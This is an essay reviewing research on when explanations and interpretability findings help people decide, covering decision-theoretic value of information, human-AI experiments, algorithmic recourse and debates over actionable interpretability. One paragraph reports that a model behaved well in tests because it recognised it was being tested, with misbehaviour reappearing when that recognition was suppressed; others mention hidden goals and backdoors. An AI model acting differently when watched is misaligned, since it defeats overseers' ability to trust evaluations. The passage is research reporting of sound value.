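Their example is a physician who must decide whether to order a biopsy. Suppose that a biopsy pays 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, that going without one always pays 0.5, and that 40% of patients have the disease. (The payoff for going without ignores whether the patient was ill, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short.)

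With no signal, the best the physician can do is to pick the action with the higher average payoff:

R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

A biopsy for everyone pays 0.4 on average and a biopsy for no one pays 0.5, so the baseline R_∅ is 0.5. With a signal, she can pick the best action for each value v that she might see:

R_V = average over v of (max over a of E[u(a, s) | v])

A perfect test would let her order biopsies for exactly the 40% who are ill, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The value of information is the difference,

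Δ = R_V − R_∅

which is 0.2 for the perfect test. Two imperfect tests show what can happen in between.

| Test | Probability of disease after the result | Shannon information | R_V | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% for everyone | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weak | 45% for two thirds of patients, 30% for one third | 0.015 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stronger | 70% for one third, 25% for two thirds | 0.14 bits | 0.567 | 0.067 |
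| Perfect | 100% for the ill, 0% for the healthy | 0.97 bits | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A biopsy's expected payoff equals the probability of disease, so it is worth ordering only when that probability is above 50%. Neither result of the weak test raises the probability above 50%, so the physician sends everyone home, as she would have done without the test. The test is informative and explicit, since it prints a percentage she understands, but it is worth nothing to her because it never changes what she does.

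The test's value of zero depends on the payoffs and on her other evidence. If the payoff from going without a biopsy were only 0.35, she would order one for everybody without the test, and the test would be worth 0.017 because it would spare the 30% group a biopsy. Under the original payoffs, three such weak tests with independent errors are together worth 0.016, although each alone is worth nothing. If all three give the higher result, the probability of disease rises to 55% and a biopsy becomes worthwhile. Researchers who discard a weak signal after trying it on its own may therefore lose useful information.

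The formula for R_V doesn't include the reasons behind a result. If the stronger test were a lamp that turned red for the patients at 70%, it would be worth just as much, provided the physician knew how often red goes with disease. She has to decode the result in that limited sense, but she doesn't need to know what makes the lamp turn red.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

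Guo and colleagues define an explanation as anything computed from a model's inputs and its prediction. A heatmap that marks the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a risk score would count, and so would the most similar past case. Call the inputs X, the prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. Their Proposition 1 states that

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}

so an ideal agent who already has the inputs and the prediction does no better with the explanation as well.

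The proof is that an ideal agent can ignore an explanation it has, so having one can't make it worse off, and lacking one can't either, because the agent can compute the explanation from X and Ŷ and then act as it would have if given it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had already made this point about experiments on AI advice.

A corollary is that if the agent has all the model's inputs, the model's *prediction* adds nothing either. The ideal agent is assumed to know the true probability of each state given every possible input, so it already knows everything that training could teach a model about the task. When a model's knowledge consists of such regularities, it is valuable to someone who has the inputs only because that person falls short of the ideal.

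Guo and colleagues conclude that offering people explanations "assumes irrationality". That seems like the wrong word for most of what follows, since a person who can't factor a large number in her head isn't irrational. They describe people's limits more usefully in an appendix:

- A *misinformed* agent gets only a blurred version of the inputs, like a doctor who can't make out a faint shadow on an X-ray. An explanation may be easier for her to connect with the disease than the X-ray is.
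- A *misoptimizing* agent has accurate beliefs but chooses badly, perhaps because she is short of time. An explanation may help her to judge whether the model's prediction is right, so that she can simply adopt it.
- An *uninformed* agent has no idea how the inputs or the predictions relate to the disease. A heatmap is useless to her because she can't tell a sensible one from a silly one. She needs something that states the answer directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

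Actionability is therefore a separate requirement from explicitness, although the two are connected. For the ideal agent, explicitness makes no difference, and "437" is worth exactly as much as "19 × 23". For a limited agent, it can determine whether the information is usable at all, as decryption does for an army. Making information more explicit can raise its value to a person, but only up to a limit set by the decision she faces. With the weak test that limit is zero, so further decoding would not help her.

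### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues begin their procedure for evaluating explanations with this ceiling, the *theoretic value* R_X − R_∅. It is the most anyone could gain from using the inputs perfectly, and it is the same for every explanation method because it depends only on the task. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, thinks recent calls to judge interpretability by concreteness and validation leave out this step. If the ceiling is low, an experiment on that task can't distinguish a good method from a bad one.

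The *human-complementary value* is the part of the ceiling that people's own decisions don't already capture. Researchers collect decisions from people who have no explanation, give those decisions to an ideal agent as its only signal, and subtract their value to the agent from R_X. Suppose a patient's file contains enough to settle the diagnosis, so that R_X is 0.7. A physician working alone orders biopsies for a third of her patients. Of those patients, 70% are ill, as are 25% of the rest. Her decisions then carry the same information as the stronger test, so they are worth 0.567 to the ideal agent, and an explanation could add at most 0.133. The measure detects missing information but not poor use of it. If a physician were wrong about every patient, an explanation would have nothing to add, because the ideal agent would do the opposite of whatever she chose.

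Researchers can also ask how much a particular explanation adds to the human decisions. This amounts to conditional probing with payoffs in place of log penalties.

The *behavioural value* is the average payoff of people who get the explanation minus the average payoff of people who don't, ideally with the two groups assigned at random. It can be negative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar separation, defining a signal's value by its best possible use and treating people's tendency to misread or overweight AI advice as a separate problem. Both approaches use the ideal agent only as a benchmark for real people, without assuming that they reason like it.

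Guo and colleagues tested the procedure on chest X-rays from a public hospital database. The state was whether the patient had a heart problem, which they inferred from blood tests, and they used the biopsy payoffs above for a hypothetical decision. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so explanations had room to help. Of the four kinds of explanation they then tested, two scored how much each part of the image contributed to the model's prediction, and two showed a similar past X-ray. The past X-rays carried more information on their own than the scores did, but all four kinds were worth far less than 0.12 to an agent who couldn't see the X-ray itself.

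The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. But no doctor took part, and the "human" decisions came from rules that the team applied to radiologists' written reports. Because the theoretic and complementary values are nearly equal, those decisions must have been worth almost nothing to the ideal agent. X-ray reports may contain little information about this heart problem, but it is just as possible that the rules poorly imitated a doctor's judgment.

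A radiologist could also, in principle, beat the "upper bound" of 0.12. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent that memorised the data would appear infallible. To avoid this, the team sorted similar cases into groups and let the agent see only the group. The 0.12 is therefore the value of knowing a patient's group, whereas a radiologist sees the actual image. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that people in an experiment should get the same simplified signals as the ideal agent.

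### Auditing a model

Their other demonstration concerns acting on the machine. They trained two small language models on online comments, one with toxic comments and one without. An auditor saw a prompt, a continuation and an explanation, and had to decide whether the continuation came from the model trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal states into many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. A larger language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a short description of the texts that activated each feature, and the auditor saw one to five of these descriptions.

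For an ideal agent, three descriptions were about as good as five, and they supplied roughly 96% of the available value without the text. The auditors gained much less. One or two descriptions did not measurably improve their accuracy, three improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. Guo and colleagues infer that the auditors weren't extracting the information in the descriptions, and suggest training them. But the auditors were also Qwen3-14B, the model that had written the descriptions, so the figures measure how well a language model used its own descriptions of another network's features. People might do better or worse.

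The audit also shows a limit of Proposition 1, whose proof works only if the agent could compute the explanation from what it already has. Guo and colleagues count summaries of internal states as explanations of this kind because, they argue, the input and the prediction determine them. That holds if everyone knows which model is running. But an auditor is trying to find out what sort of model it is, and two models can produce the same output from the same input through different internal states. Even an ideal auditor could therefore learn something new by looking at those states. The case for looking inside a model thus seems stronger when the decision is about the model than when it is about a patient whose file the doctor already has.

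### How much explanations have helped people

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "370 studies" to show that explanations have mostly disappointed in practice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis they cite, covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The papers all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are older than today's.

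Vaccaro and colleagues express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI help did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Nearly half of the effect sizes came from conditions with explanations, and getting an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

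Who was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. The combination beat both people and the AI when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. For fake hotel reviews, they managed 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the advice.

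An average close to zero could mean that explanations are bad or that the tasks left them nothing to add. Guo and colleagues tried to tell which by re-analysing two earlier experiments with real participants. One asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so explanations had plenty of room to help, and highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. The other asked people to judge whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study. That is plausible, but two studies with known results are a weak test, and a forecast of an unfinished experiment would be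 more convincing.

In the hotel study, highlighting *random* words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is genuine, so much of the 10-point gain from the real highlights may not have come from the information in them. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely, or makes them more willing to follow the AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found another possible reason for the poor average. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants received explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). They did better than that benchmark when participants received both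 (g = 0.30), although the estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

Still, this is roughly what decision theory predicts. The ideal agent knows from the start how often each signal occurs with each state. Real participants have to learn this, and in most of these experiments they couldn't. They were much like Guo's uninformed agent, who can't benefit from a heatmap however good it is.

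### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler theory of why explanations so often fail. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's advice. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

Suppose an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the claim or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. (If it does, that path fails, but there may be another.) Now suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may be an accurate account of the model's reasoning, but the reviewer could still go on to call the film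 terrible, so the reader has to read the whole review to check the answer.

In their view, it therefore matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. A justification the AI made up afterwards is enough if the person can check it. Even an AI that is usually wrong can help. For example, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly can benefit from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, if she can always recognise its correct answers. She accepts those and classifies the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

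Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together beat either alone. The combination won in all five tasks where the explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also won when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results had been published.

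Later experiments mostly fit the theory. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared important features, similar examples and both together, and found no benefit over advice alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words made people follow correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). People overruled wrong advice about as often as before (37.7%, against 40.0%), so the gain doesn't show that they got better at spotting errors. In a large preregistered experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something to check.

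Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested verification in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the question and the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. That gap is about four judgments out of 152, so the working may have had no effect. But when language models did the judging, with no room to reason for themselves, the same kind of working raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. The working helped only the readers who couldn't do the mathematics on the spot, so verifiability, like explicitness, seems to depend on the reader.

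Using language models as judges, Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to give less verifiable justifications, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. One small model's errors became harder to catch after its developers trained it on people's preferences between answers, probably because the training made all its answers more fluent. Rewording the justifications or adding honest expressions of doubt didn't help, but adding new material did. For mathematics, the new material was a comparison of the model's answer with its other attempts at the problem, and for factual questions it was an outside fact-check. The fact-check isn't computed from the model's inputs and prediction, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply to it, and it could help even an ideal agent.

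Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations *must* be verifiable. A doctor can't verify a particular diagnosis from a summary of how often a model is wrong about elderly patients, but the summary may prompt her to rely on her own examination when she sees an elderly patient. Guo and colleagues are right that this can improve decisions. Fok and Weld nearly concede the point when they say that people can do well by knowing when an automatic system tends to fail, as photographers do when they override a camera's exposure setting in snow. "Only to the extent" is therefore too strong, though it has held up well as a rule of thumb about explanations of single answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) makes a related distinction between helping people to weigh the evidence themselves and helping them to understand the AI, and a doctor with one patient in front of her usually needs the evidence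 more.

### When nobody knows the payoffs

All of these calculations assume a utility function, and real tasks seldom come with one. No hospital has a table of how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed tumour, and doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for a young patient than for an old one. If researchers invent the payoffs, the value they calculate for the information depends on those invented payoffs.

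Guo and colleagues reply that researchers can calculate the value for a whole class of payoffs at once. When there are two states and two actions, the physician's choice depends only on whether the probability of disease is above a threshold. In the biopsy problem, the threshold equals the payoff for going without a biopsy, which was 0.5. Researchers can instead try every threshold from 0 to 1. Each threshold corresponds to a *scoring rule*, which rewards people according to the probabilities they state and the outcome. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much for any decision that depends on that state, including decisions with more than two actions.

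The weak test, for example, has value only for thresholds between 0.30 and 0.45. The stronger test has value for thresholds between 0.25 and 0.70, and is worth more than the weak one throughout that range. A hospital can therefore prefer the stronger test without agreeing on any payoffs.

Other pairs of tests can't be ranked this way. For example, a test might rule out the disease for one patient in five and leave the others with a 50% chance of having it. At a threshold of 0.2, when the doctor would otherwise order a biopsy for everyone, this test is worth 0.04 and the stronger test is worth nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, the stronger test is worth 0.067 and the ruling-out test is worth nothing. Doctors therefore have to say what they care about before these two tests can be ranked.

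For cases like this, Guo and colleagues propose reporting a signal's lowest value over all thresholds. That value is always zero, because someone with a threshold of 0 orders a biopsy whatever any test shows. The proposal works only if someone first excludes the thresholds that no reasonable doctor would hold. If that leaves 0.35 to 0.6, the stronger test is worth at least 0.033 to everyone whose threshold is in that range. Choosing the range is still a value judgment, but a much easier one than choosing a single threshold. Hullman accepts that some subjectivity will remain and asks mainly that researchers be open about it. She notes that many studies never tell participants how they will score the decisions, or tell them one rule and then apply another, so a sensible choice under the rule participants had in mind can look like a mistake.

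Varying the payoffs still leaves the list of actions fixed, which may matter more for the question of decoding. The doctor with the triage score is deciding whether to phone a patient. If she also learns that the word "overdose" came up inside the model, she may think of an antidote that wasn't among the options she was considering. The ideal agent never discovers a new option this way, because it starts with every action on its list. Researchers could add the antidote and recalculate, but somebody would first have to understand enough of the model's grounds to think of it.

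## Criteria for actionable explanations and interpretability findings

Researchers usually judge whether an explanation is actionable by rough criteria, and rarely calculate its value to the person who receives it. These criteria differ in who is supposed to act, what they act on and what counts as success. An explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant get approved next time may be useless to a bank engineer who wants the model to make fewer mistakes, and vice versa.

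### Advice on how to change a decision

The applicant's problem has its own field, called algorithmic recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by altering inputs that they can actually alter. Suppose a bank's model computes

score = 0.04 × income in thousands + 0.02 × age − 0.5 × defaults − 2.8

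and the bank lends to anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant aged 30 with an income of 40 thousand and one past default scores 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 2.8 = −1.1. She could make up the difference by earning 27.5 thousand more, since 27.5 × 0.04 = 1.1. She would also qualify if she were 85, since 55 extra years × 0.02 = 1.1. Both statements are true and equally explicit, and she understands both perfectly well. The first may be of some use to her, but the second is of none.

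Ustun and colleagues therefore sort a model's inputs by whether the person can change them. They treat age as immutable. Some inputs, such as whether someone has a PhD, can change in only one direction. Marital status can change, but they would not count it as actionable. The applicant in the example can't undo her default, but if it drops off her record after a few years, the raise she needs falls to 15 thousand.

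What remains is to find the cheapest change that works:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = accept and a ∈ A(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's current inputs, a for a change to them, f for the model, and A(x) for the set of changes that are feasible for her. Cost can be any reasonable measure of difficulty. Ustun and colleagues suggest using percentiles, so that a raise counts as large if it would move her past many other people. For linear models like this one, standard optimisation software either finds the change with the lowest cost or proves that none exists. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list of options a *flipset*. In their example, one option is to cut credit cards from five to three, and another is to open both a savings account and a retirement account.

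A proof that no change works can matter as much as a flipset. Suppose nobody in the applicant's line of work earns more than 60 thousand, and the default stays on her record. Her best possible score is then 2.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 2.8 = −0.3, so the bank will refuse her whatever she does. A 45-year-old colleague with the same record could just reach 0. The model is transparent enough for her to check every step of the arithmetic, but she still can't get the loan. Knowing this may help her, since she can stop trying and go to another bank. Ordinary explanation methods don't give her this information, because failing to find a workable change doesn't prove that none exists.

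She can also use a flipset without decoding the model. Ustun and colleagues say that the changes it lists don't reflect the main reasons for the decision and aren't meant to reveal how the model works. If the bank tells her that another 27.5 thousand in income would change the decision, she doesn't need the coefficients. But if the bank retrains the model while she is looking for a better job, the advice may no longer hold, and she has no way to tell.

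A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that this doesn't tell people how to make those changes. They propose searching instead for the smallest *intervention*, meaning an action a person takes, together with its effects. The applicant can't change her income directly, but suppose she takes a three-year course to qualify for a better job. She will be 33 by then, which adds 0.06 to her score and lowers the raise she needs to 26 thousand. But if she borrows to pay for the course and defaults on that loan too, she will need a raise of 38.5 thousand.

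None of that information is in the bank's formula, so she could decode the model completely and still pick the wrong plan. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) concludes that explaining a decision and recommending an action require different levels of causal knowledge. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that no one can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. One method can still find advice that works with high probability using only a diagram of which features affect which.

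An explanation may also help the applicant more than the bank. If she closes two credit cards because a flipset listed that as a way to get approved, she may get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may want some inputs people can't change, partly because those are harder to manipulate. They show that a model can be as accurate as the data allow and still leave some people permanently without recourse.

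Legislators have mostly required reasons, not advice. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must send a notice giving the principal reason. Ustun and colleagues propose adding a flipset, a list of changes the applicant could make to reverse the decision, because such notices often contain nothing a person can act on. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could probably comply by telling an applicant that a model scored her application and that her income and her default counted against her, without saying what would change the result.

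### Findings that lead to decisions

In interpretability research, the people who act are more often those who build or use a model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. They define actions as decisions that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. Read strictly, this definition doesn't require the decisions to be better, which is what the value of information depends on. An explanation that led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis would qualify. They do say that actions should "ideally" lead to improvements, and the two axes along which they grade work mostly fix the problem.

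*Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with code. *Validation* is how well someone has tested whether the action helps. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post to the paper, most existing work is low on both.

The fact-editing experiments that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in another city rank high on both axes, since the researchers specified the edit exactly and measured its effects. But edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the edit's success did not confirm the finding about where the model stores facts. Neither axis measures whether the action would have worked without the insight, although the definition seems to require that the action depend on it.

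Orgad and colleagues want researchers to say who could act on a finding, and list five audiences. Developers want to know which training examples or parts of a model to change. Engineers who deploy a model want explanations of its errors. Experts such as doctors want explanations in terms of their own field, and ordinary users want a rough rationale that helps them trust or overrule an answer. Policymakers and auditors want summaries of the whole system. The loan applicant is not on the list, because she doesn't use the model herself; the bank uses it to assess her. The paper treats recourse as a neighbouring field with a narrower aim, which is reasonable, but a finding could satisfy all five audiences without helping her.

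They then propose tests that depend on the kind of action. The first four below are for changes to a model's output, and the other three are for people who work with that output.

| Test | What researchers check | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with simpler methods | Whether the method beats prompting or fine-tuning | A carefully worded request has the same effect |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the identified part changes the behaviour as predicted | A probe reads a signal that the model never uses |
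| Generalization | Whether the finding holds for other inputs, training runs and model sizes | A mechanism found in a small model is missing from a large one |
| Specificity | Whether unrelated behaviour stays the same | Moving the Eiffel Tower also moves the Louvre |
| Task improvement | Whether people decide better or faster | Doctors make the same errors as before |
| Understandability | Whether the intended audience can make sense of it | A doctor reads that "layers 7 and 9 interact" |
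| Reliability | Whether similar cases get similar explanations | A heatmap changes when the X-ray shifts slightly |

For policy, they add a looser test: whether a finding makes audits or monitoring feasible at lower cost than blunt measures such as pausing a deployment.

Comparison with simpler methods is probably the most demanding criterion. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers judge their methods too leniently by comparing them only with one another, and cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better. Some of their own examples don't clearly pass this test. In one competition, people using interpretability tools detected 49% of the backdoors, or hidden triggers, planted in image classifiers. That was better than the results from the tools used for comparison, but those were interpretability tools too.

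Another example is a system that sends each query to a cheap model or an expensive one. It matched the accuracy of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at up to 98% lower cost. Orgad and colleagues admit in an appendix that the system uses a separate scoring program, not an interpretability method. The engineers decided when to trust the cheap model without looking inside it, so the example counts against the idea that people must decode a model before they can act sensibly on its outputs.

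### Why an understandable explanation may be false, and a true one useless

Understandability, in the paper's words, is "orthogonal to faithfulness", so researchers have to test for each separately. A diagram of the parts of a network that compute an answer may be accurate but mean nothing to a doctor. Conversely, if a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of "insufficient savings", she will easily understand the reason, but it is false if the model has no input for savings. Researchers therefore can't find out whether an explanation is true of the model by asking people if it seems clear or sensible, or whether people can follow it by changing the model's parts to see what happens.

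Whether an explanation's faithfulness to the model or its understandability matters more depends on who is acting. An engineer who lets a program edit the model may need only an accurate list of places to change, even if no one can read it. A doctor checking a single answer may need only a justification she can verify, as in Fok and Weld's maze example. An applicant advised to save money needs both, because if the advice is unfaithful to the model she will save for nothing, and if she can't understand it she can't follow it.

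An accurate explanation isn't necessarily usable, or vice versa. In practice, accuracy and usability may well conflict. Shortening an explanation until a busy doctor can use it will usually make it less accurate. Orgad and colleagues don't discuss this trade-off in any detail, although a hospital that buys such a system would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for usability.

To measure understandability, the paper points to benchmarks that score an explanation by how closely it matches concepts experts already have, such as the items in a standard clinical score for organ failure. That works when a model has relearned what doctors know. But if the model has picked up a regularity that medicine has no name for, an accurate explanation of it will score badly. The paper also praises a study that taught grandmasters new concepts from a chess program, and a benchmark of familiar chess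 concepts would presumably have given those low scores too. A low score may therefore mean either that an explanation is obscure or that its content is new.

### Conditions that a designer can test

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that the definition of interpretability must itself be actionable. People who design and certify models should be able to use it to test whether a model meets the definition, and to see what to change if it doesn't. The paper argues that existing definitions don't let them do either.

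*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) states its own definition as four symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same. In the paper's example, replacing z with −z does not change its absolute value.

*Inference equivariance* holds if the user can predict the model's outputs. For example, when a model decides on a loan application, someone can translate its decision into terms the applicant understands. Someone can also translate the application into those terms first and let her work out the decision herself. The two decisions must match for every possible application.

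Nobody can check every possible input, however. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues say this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It falls short by about fifty zeros, but it is still far too many to check.) They therefore add *information invariance*. The model should boil its input X down to a much smaller Z that keeps everything relevant to the output Y:

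I(Y; X | Z) = 0

Under this condition, someone who already knows Z would learn nothing more about Y from X. On a loan form with forty boxes, Z could be the three numbers the model uses. But Z could also be the score alone, which determines the verdict but doesn't explain it, so the condition is weak by itself.

*Concept-closure invariance* requires that the model's variables mean what the user takes them to mean, which rules out the bare score unless it already means something to the user. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because the two words apply to the same objects. If the bank counts any payment thirty days late as a default, but the applicant thinks a default means never paying, the translation fails and she will predict the wrong verdicts.

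*Structural invariance* requires the model to belong to a class the user can reason about. The paper's example is again the exclusive-or. Like the linear reader, a student who can think only in weighted sums can't reproduce it, but a researcher who can add a term for "both inputs are 1" can. The class of models a person can reason about plays much the same role as V in V-information.

Barbiero and colleagues disqualify heatmaps under the second condition and sparse autoencoders under the fourth. An unconstrained deep network also fails, however accurate it is, when doctors need a risk score that never falls as a measurement gets worse. The approach is useful because it can produce requirements like this one, which a regulator can test before a hospital installs the system. A regulator can hardly test in advance whether the system will "inform or guide" anyone's decisions.

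The loan model passes all four tests for an applicant who can add weighted numbers and uses the bank's vocabulary, but it gives her no recourse if she can't earn more than 60 thousand. This suggests that Barbiero and colleagues are wrong to say that actionability follows directly from being able to intervene on a model's concepts and compute counterfactuals, since she can compute as many counterfactuals as she likes and none of them is feasible. If the bank instead used an opaque network, and its software found by trial and error that another 20 thousand would flip the decision, she could act on that result even though the network would fail at least some of the tests.

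The tests also require knowing which class of models a user can reason about, which the paper assumes as given. Measuring this class for real people is difficult for most of the same reasons that measuring V is, so in practice a designer would have to guess, and could certify a model as interpretable for an imaginary user. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also objects that the framework does not spell out what goes wrong in practice when a method violates a symmetry, and that researchers who look only for structure that suits people may overlook other structure that affects what the model does. The second problem is serious for anyone trying to find out what a model knows that people don't. Barbiero and colleagues do only hypothesize that their four symmetries are sufficient, and allow that future work may add others.

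### Whether findings have to be useful

Some researchers doubt that interpretability should be judged by whether people can act on its findings. The dispute intensified in December 2025, when Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that their team would shift from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to working on problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. The team would measure progress by *proxy tasks*, which use today's models to give objective feedback about a goal researchers can't test yet.

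Their argument draws on their own disappointing work with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had judged the autoencoders largely by how closely a few active features could reconstruct a model's internal states. The reconstructions improved, but the team couldn't tell what the improvement meant. They learned more by predicting that a classifier built on these supposedly interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and finding that it mostly didn't.

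Their favourite success needed only partial understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising when someone was testing it. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's internal states, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The researchers had derived the pattern from one pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what was going on.

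The pragmatic standard is broad enough to include tasks that test understanding. For example, Google DeepMind counts discovering a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model as a proxy task. A falsifiable prediction about what a model will do can also serve as the task, provided that the phenomenon matters for the larger goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda separates two benefits of such tests. They help researchers avoid fooling themselves about what is true and, if chosen well, keep them from collecting useless truths. The first benefit should appeal even to people who care only about understanding.

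*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the post with a story about Venetian glass. Around 1600, glassmakers in Murano were doing the practical work of grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve the spyglass, and Venice's senators doubled his salary after he showed them ships fifty miles away. Then he pointed it at the sky, which had no obvious practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar chance to find out what thinking is, and that they should take it even if nobody can name a use. On this view, a finding can succeed without anyone acting on it.

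A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, but had long been thinking about the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph. This concession brings the two sides closer than their titles suggest, because a question that an observation could settle is fairly close to a falsifiable prediction.

Researchers still disagree about how long to pursue a question without results. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years. It gives open-ended exploration around two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task to validate it and move on if they can't find one. In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Another commenter answers that the vast majority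 of progress comes from modest improvements. A third wonders whether curiosity is a safe guide, since it drove much of the AI research that now worries people. The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because we rarely hear about the curious people who, unlike Galileo, found nothing.

Orgad and colleagues say that they don't disagree with Bau. They want researchers to track actionability, without requiring every project to score well on it right away. But they also want the field to reward actionable work, and a reviewer who does so will have fewer places left for other work. A 2021 account of how certain layers of a language model act as a kind of memory helped inspire later work on editing facts, yet Orgad and colleagues place it at the low end of both axes on their map. A reviewer using their yardstick in 2021 would have had little reason to favour it.

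One such case doesn't show how often low-scoring work later proves useful. A 2024 study that Orgad and colleagues cite found that researchers who cite interpretability papers mostly borrow ideas from them and rarely credit them with changing how anyone trains or evaluates models. This could mean that the findings were useless, or that they are useful mainly through the ideas they provide, which take a long time to find a use. Tracking a few hundred older papers to see which eventually led to a tested action would provide better evidence than further argument about Galileo.

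## When decoded knowledge does not let people correct the model

An engineer who can decode the right answer from a model's internal states can't necessarily make the model give that answer. Several teams tried to do this in 2025 and 2026, and they mostly failed.

### From a probe to a changed answer

The attempts follow roughly the same steps. Researchers fit a probe and check it on new cases. They then choose a layer and a direction, push the model's states in that direction while it runs, and see whether the output changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, defines three terms for what these steps can establish. A feature is *weakly decodable* if a probe can predict it on new cases of the kind it was fitted to. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe still works, without retraining, when someone alters the input so that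 the right answer changes. It is *steerable* if editing the state makes the model act as it would have acted on the altered input.

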